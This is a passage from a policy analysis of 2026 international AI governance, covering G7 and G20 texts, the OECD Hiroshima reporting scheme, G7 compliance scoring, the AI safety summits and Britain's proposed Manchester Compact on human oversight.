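Two phrases elsewhere in the growth statement sound closer to export policy. The leaders called on all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions", but that paragraph is about energy supplies during the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz. The leaders also agreed to deepen their exchanges on weaknesses in strategic industries, partly to address "the risk of technology leakage". That supports more talks about keeping technology from rivals, but it doesn't commit Japan or the EU to match any US control.

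The words about impartial evaluations come from a different text, the G7 leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors. The leaders only describe such evaluations as beneficial, and the stated purpose is "to objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety". Their actual promise, a few lines later, is to support this research together with "relevant stakeholders". Bitter quotes the leaders as agreeing to "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models but leaves out the purpose, so the quotation sounds like a plan for joint testing of frontier systems.

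Ministers have to assess progress on children's safety by the end of 2026. This work might produce a common way to test whether a chatbot is safe for a 12-year-old, but it gives no government a right to test Mythos 5.

Neither text promises anyone access to a model or aligns any export control. The leaders were much more specific about critical minerals. According to Macron, they backed 195 projects worth €64 billion in joint investment to reduce their dependence on a few suppliers. Kirton (2026) counts 35 commitments in the minerals declaration in *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance*, the most of any of the nine texts. The difference probably reflects the members' interests. They all worry about buying minerals from China, so each gains from joint investment. But one member has the frontier models the others want, and it would have to give up some control over them in an agreement.

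### What followed the summit

At the closing press conference, Macron described a more ambitious plan than any in the growth statement, under which democracies would build a platform to set common standards for frontier models and share what they learned about cyber threats. He said the leaders had agreed on this and that ministers would finalise it in September.

The idea was still under discussion in late September, when Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to foreign counterparts about an organisation to tackle AI safety, according to CP24's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October, four months after Évian. 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, reports that the meeting produced a chair's statement on AI security, with a high-level expert group as one option.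 The statement didn't need unanimous approval.

On 9 November France published Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a declaration on advanced AI. Canada issued the same text as a joint declaration. It begins by stating a shared interest in AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". Allies that were cut off in June would want wording like "widely available". But the declaration is a statement of position, so it doesn't entitle a Polish bank, for example, to an account with Anthropic.

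### The Hiroshima reporting scheme

The G7 has done better with a more modest project. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, it wrote the Hiroshima code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. After a ministers' meeting in Trento in March 2024, officials asked the OECD, a research and policy organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, to design a way to find out whether anyone was following the code, according to the G7 Italian Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The G7 leaders endorsed the work at their summit that June.

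The OECD tested a questionnaire, opened it to everyone in February 2025 and published answers from 19 organisations that April (OECD, *A milestone in international AI transparency*). The first reports came about a year and a half after the code, which is quick for an international reporting scheme but slow compared with the pace of AI development.

In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a simpler version with separate questions for model developers, application developers and organisations that only use AI. The G7 (2026) digital ministers praised it the next day. They also planned talks with the international network of testing institutes on making risk assessments easier to compare. In their declaration, they welcomed further work by a contact group on semiconductors but didn't mention export controls.

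By 30 November 2026, the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. They came from 44 organisations, 16 of which reported in both years. Both counts of organisations assume that the unnamed US organisation listed in each year is the same one. It is probably Google, since EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* lists Google among the early respondents.

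Participation by frontier developers is narrower than the total suggests. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Canada's Cohere filed reports in 2026, as did the Paris transport operator RATP and a South Korean preparatory school. French organisations filed ten of that year's reports, Japanese organisations eight and American organisations seven. The list includes no British or Italian organisations, although both countries belong to the G7. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers are also missing.

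The OECD named 55 organisations that had pledged to report using the new version, and about 20 of them had a 2026 report listed by the end of November. Mistral and Amazon had pledged but not yet filed. They may still do so, since the OECD accepts reports at any time.

The OECD doesn't check the answers before it publishes them, and taking part doesn't certify that an organisation follows the code, so outsiders have to do the checking. A journalist could, for example, compare Anthropic's two reports to see how the company describes its safeguards after dropping its promise to pause training. The reports are useful public evidence of how companies manage risk, but an Austrian grid operator won't learn from them whether Washington will let Anthropic keep serving foreigners.

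### What the compliance scores measure

Researchers at the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group track whether members keep their summit promises. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, gives these results:

| Commitments | G7 average | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI and quantum technology, from the 2018 and 2025 summits | 74% | 76% |
| AI, quantum and digital technology, from Kananaskis in 2025 | 91% | 84% |

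The percentages are not the share of promises that members kept. In its compliance reports, the group selects some of a summit's commitments and gives each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for no compliance. It then converts the average:

Compliance = (average score + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

If six of the G7's eight members, counting the EU, fully comply with a commitment and two partly comply, the average score is 0.75, which converts to 87.5%. If all eight only partly comply, the result is still 50%. The 91% for Kananaskis corresponds to an average score of 0.82, so most of the individual scores must have been +1.

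Kirton treats the results as evidence that the G7 is a "proven performer" on AI. They suggest that members take these promises seriously, including the United States under Trump. But the score depends on what the leaders promised. A government can fully comply with a commitment to discuss a risk by sending officials to a meeting. It can also keep a high score after cutting off its allies' access to a model if it never promised them access.

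### The AI summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain started a separate series of AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and invited China. Each government attending these summits could choose whether to sign the closing text, so the others could still sign if one refused.

| Summit | Who signed the main text | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | To study the risks of frontier AI together |
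| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the United States but not China | To work on shared thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China but not the United States or Britain | To make AI inclusive and sustainable |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | To spread AI's benefits through voluntary projects |

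At Bletchley, governments acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul, they planned to develop proposals on risk thresholds before the next summit. A shared threshold would also have helped with access. If governments had agreed on how much hacking ability made a model too dangerous for general release, Washington and its allies could have based their arguments on the same standard in June 2026.

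The Paris statement contained no such thresholds. The French hosts gave more attention to jobs, energy use and access for poorer countries. Vice President JD Vance warned there against paralysing AI with regulation, and the United States refused to sign (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*). Britain also declined, but because it thought the text gave too little practical detail on global governance and did too little on national security.

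The United States and China both returned as signatories at the New Delhi summit, but the text committed them to little. Its charter on wider access to basic AI resources was voluntary and didn't oblige any company to serve a particular country. The text had about three times as many signatories as the one at Bletchley, but the plan for common thresholds no longer appeared.

The AI summits also produced working institutions. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute (AISI) around the Bletchley summit, and the Seoul meeting led to the international network of testing institutes. Governments at Bletchley also backed a scientific report on AI risks, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with experts from about 30 countries. These bodies have been more useful for coordination than most of the declarations because their staff keep working between summits.

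### The G20 under the US presidency

The United States used its 2026 G20 presidency to argue against new AI institutions. Before ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 September, a White House official said the country would urge members not to create any, Stan reports. Canada planned to argue for more weight on public trust and safety. Sam Altman and Jensen Huang attended in person, which is unusual for a meeting between governments.

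G20 ministers adopted *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which closely match the American position. Under the principles, governments should apply their existing rules for each industry, limit new regulation to real gaps, consider what their people lose when a technology arrives late, and keep international cooperation voluntary.

The ministers also called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies". This probably made the text easier to accept, because the EU could keep enforcing its AI Act, China could keep drafting its export list, and the US Commerce Department could still send another letter like the one in June.

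In one sentence of the accompanying G20 (2026) ministerial statement, ministers encouraged all members to "promote access to secure and trustworthy AI models". This could look like a concession to countries that had lost access, since it came less than three months after the Anthropic order. It also suits an American government that wants to sell AI abroad and a Chinese one whose companies give models away. Neither government has to call a model trustworthy if it would prefer to withhold it. Members also listed several trade barriers they want to address, including forced technology transfer and some rules on storing data locally, but not export controls.

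Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called consensus in the G20 "no small feat" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). The G20 finance ministers, whose meeting ended a day earlier, did not reach consensus. China accepted only part of their text because it objected to passages on trade imbalances and debt, according to MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026), so the meeting produced a chair's statement, G20 (2026). China could accept general support for innovation but resisted wording that implied criticism of its economy, and a text on chip controls would be far harder for it to accept.

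Both G20 texts are written on behalf of the ministers "who assembled" in North Carolina. Trump had said in November 2025 that he wouldn't invite South Africa, a full member, to the 2026 meetings in the United States, so "consensus" under this presidency doesn't necessarily include every member.

The G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA* (2026) lists their priorities as growth, affordable energy and innovation, including "super intelligence". Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (2026) reported in July that Washington had cut back the G20 agenda and saw the summit largely as a setting for talks between Trump and Xi. If so, those talks may matter more for AI than the leaders' text, because the two presidents can instruct the governments that control the most advanced models without needing 18 other members to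 approve the wording.

### Membership and the Manchester Compact

The G7 is the better forum for aligning controls because it includes most of the suppliers. The United States and Japan are members, and the EU takes part alongside its largest countries. But the Netherlands, which licenses ASML's exports, has no seat of its own, South Korea attends only as a guest, and Taiwan doesn't take part. Still, G7 members can at least discuss how to keep technology from China without China vetoing the text.

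The G20 suits problems that the G7 can't solve without China, such as the release of hacking tools or the reporting of accidents. Its disadvantage is that China, Russia, India and Saudi Arabia also have to accept the wording of any agreement.

Britain will seek more from the G20 when it takes over the presidency in 2027. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Those subjects don't include access to models or export controls, so Britain would still need Washington's consent for early testing even if the compact succeeded.

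Incident disclosure looks like the most promising area for agreement. The United States and China already have a channel for serious AI incidents, and Trump's task force wants American developers to report theirs. A G20 agreement could extend the practice to other countries and define what counts as an incident. Independent checks may also be possible, since six American companies have promised to hire outside auditors or evaluators. Britain could ask developers elsewhere to do the same and publish a summary through the OECD's existing reporting scheme. That would avoid creating the new institution that Washington opposed in September.

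Governments will easily endorse the principle of human control but will find it hard to define. Chinese and American officials could both sign a statement that people must stay in charge, then disagree about whether an AI agent that runs a factory overnight complies with it. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, so British negotiators may have no law of their own to offer as a model.

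If the G20 can't agree, Britain could open the compact to any willing government, as the AI summits did. That would protect the text from a Russian or Chinese veto but make it easier for the United States to stay out, as it did in Paris. A compact on advanced AI would achieve little without the country whose companies build most of it. The United States will also have its own forum in 2027, when it takes over the G7 presidency from France.
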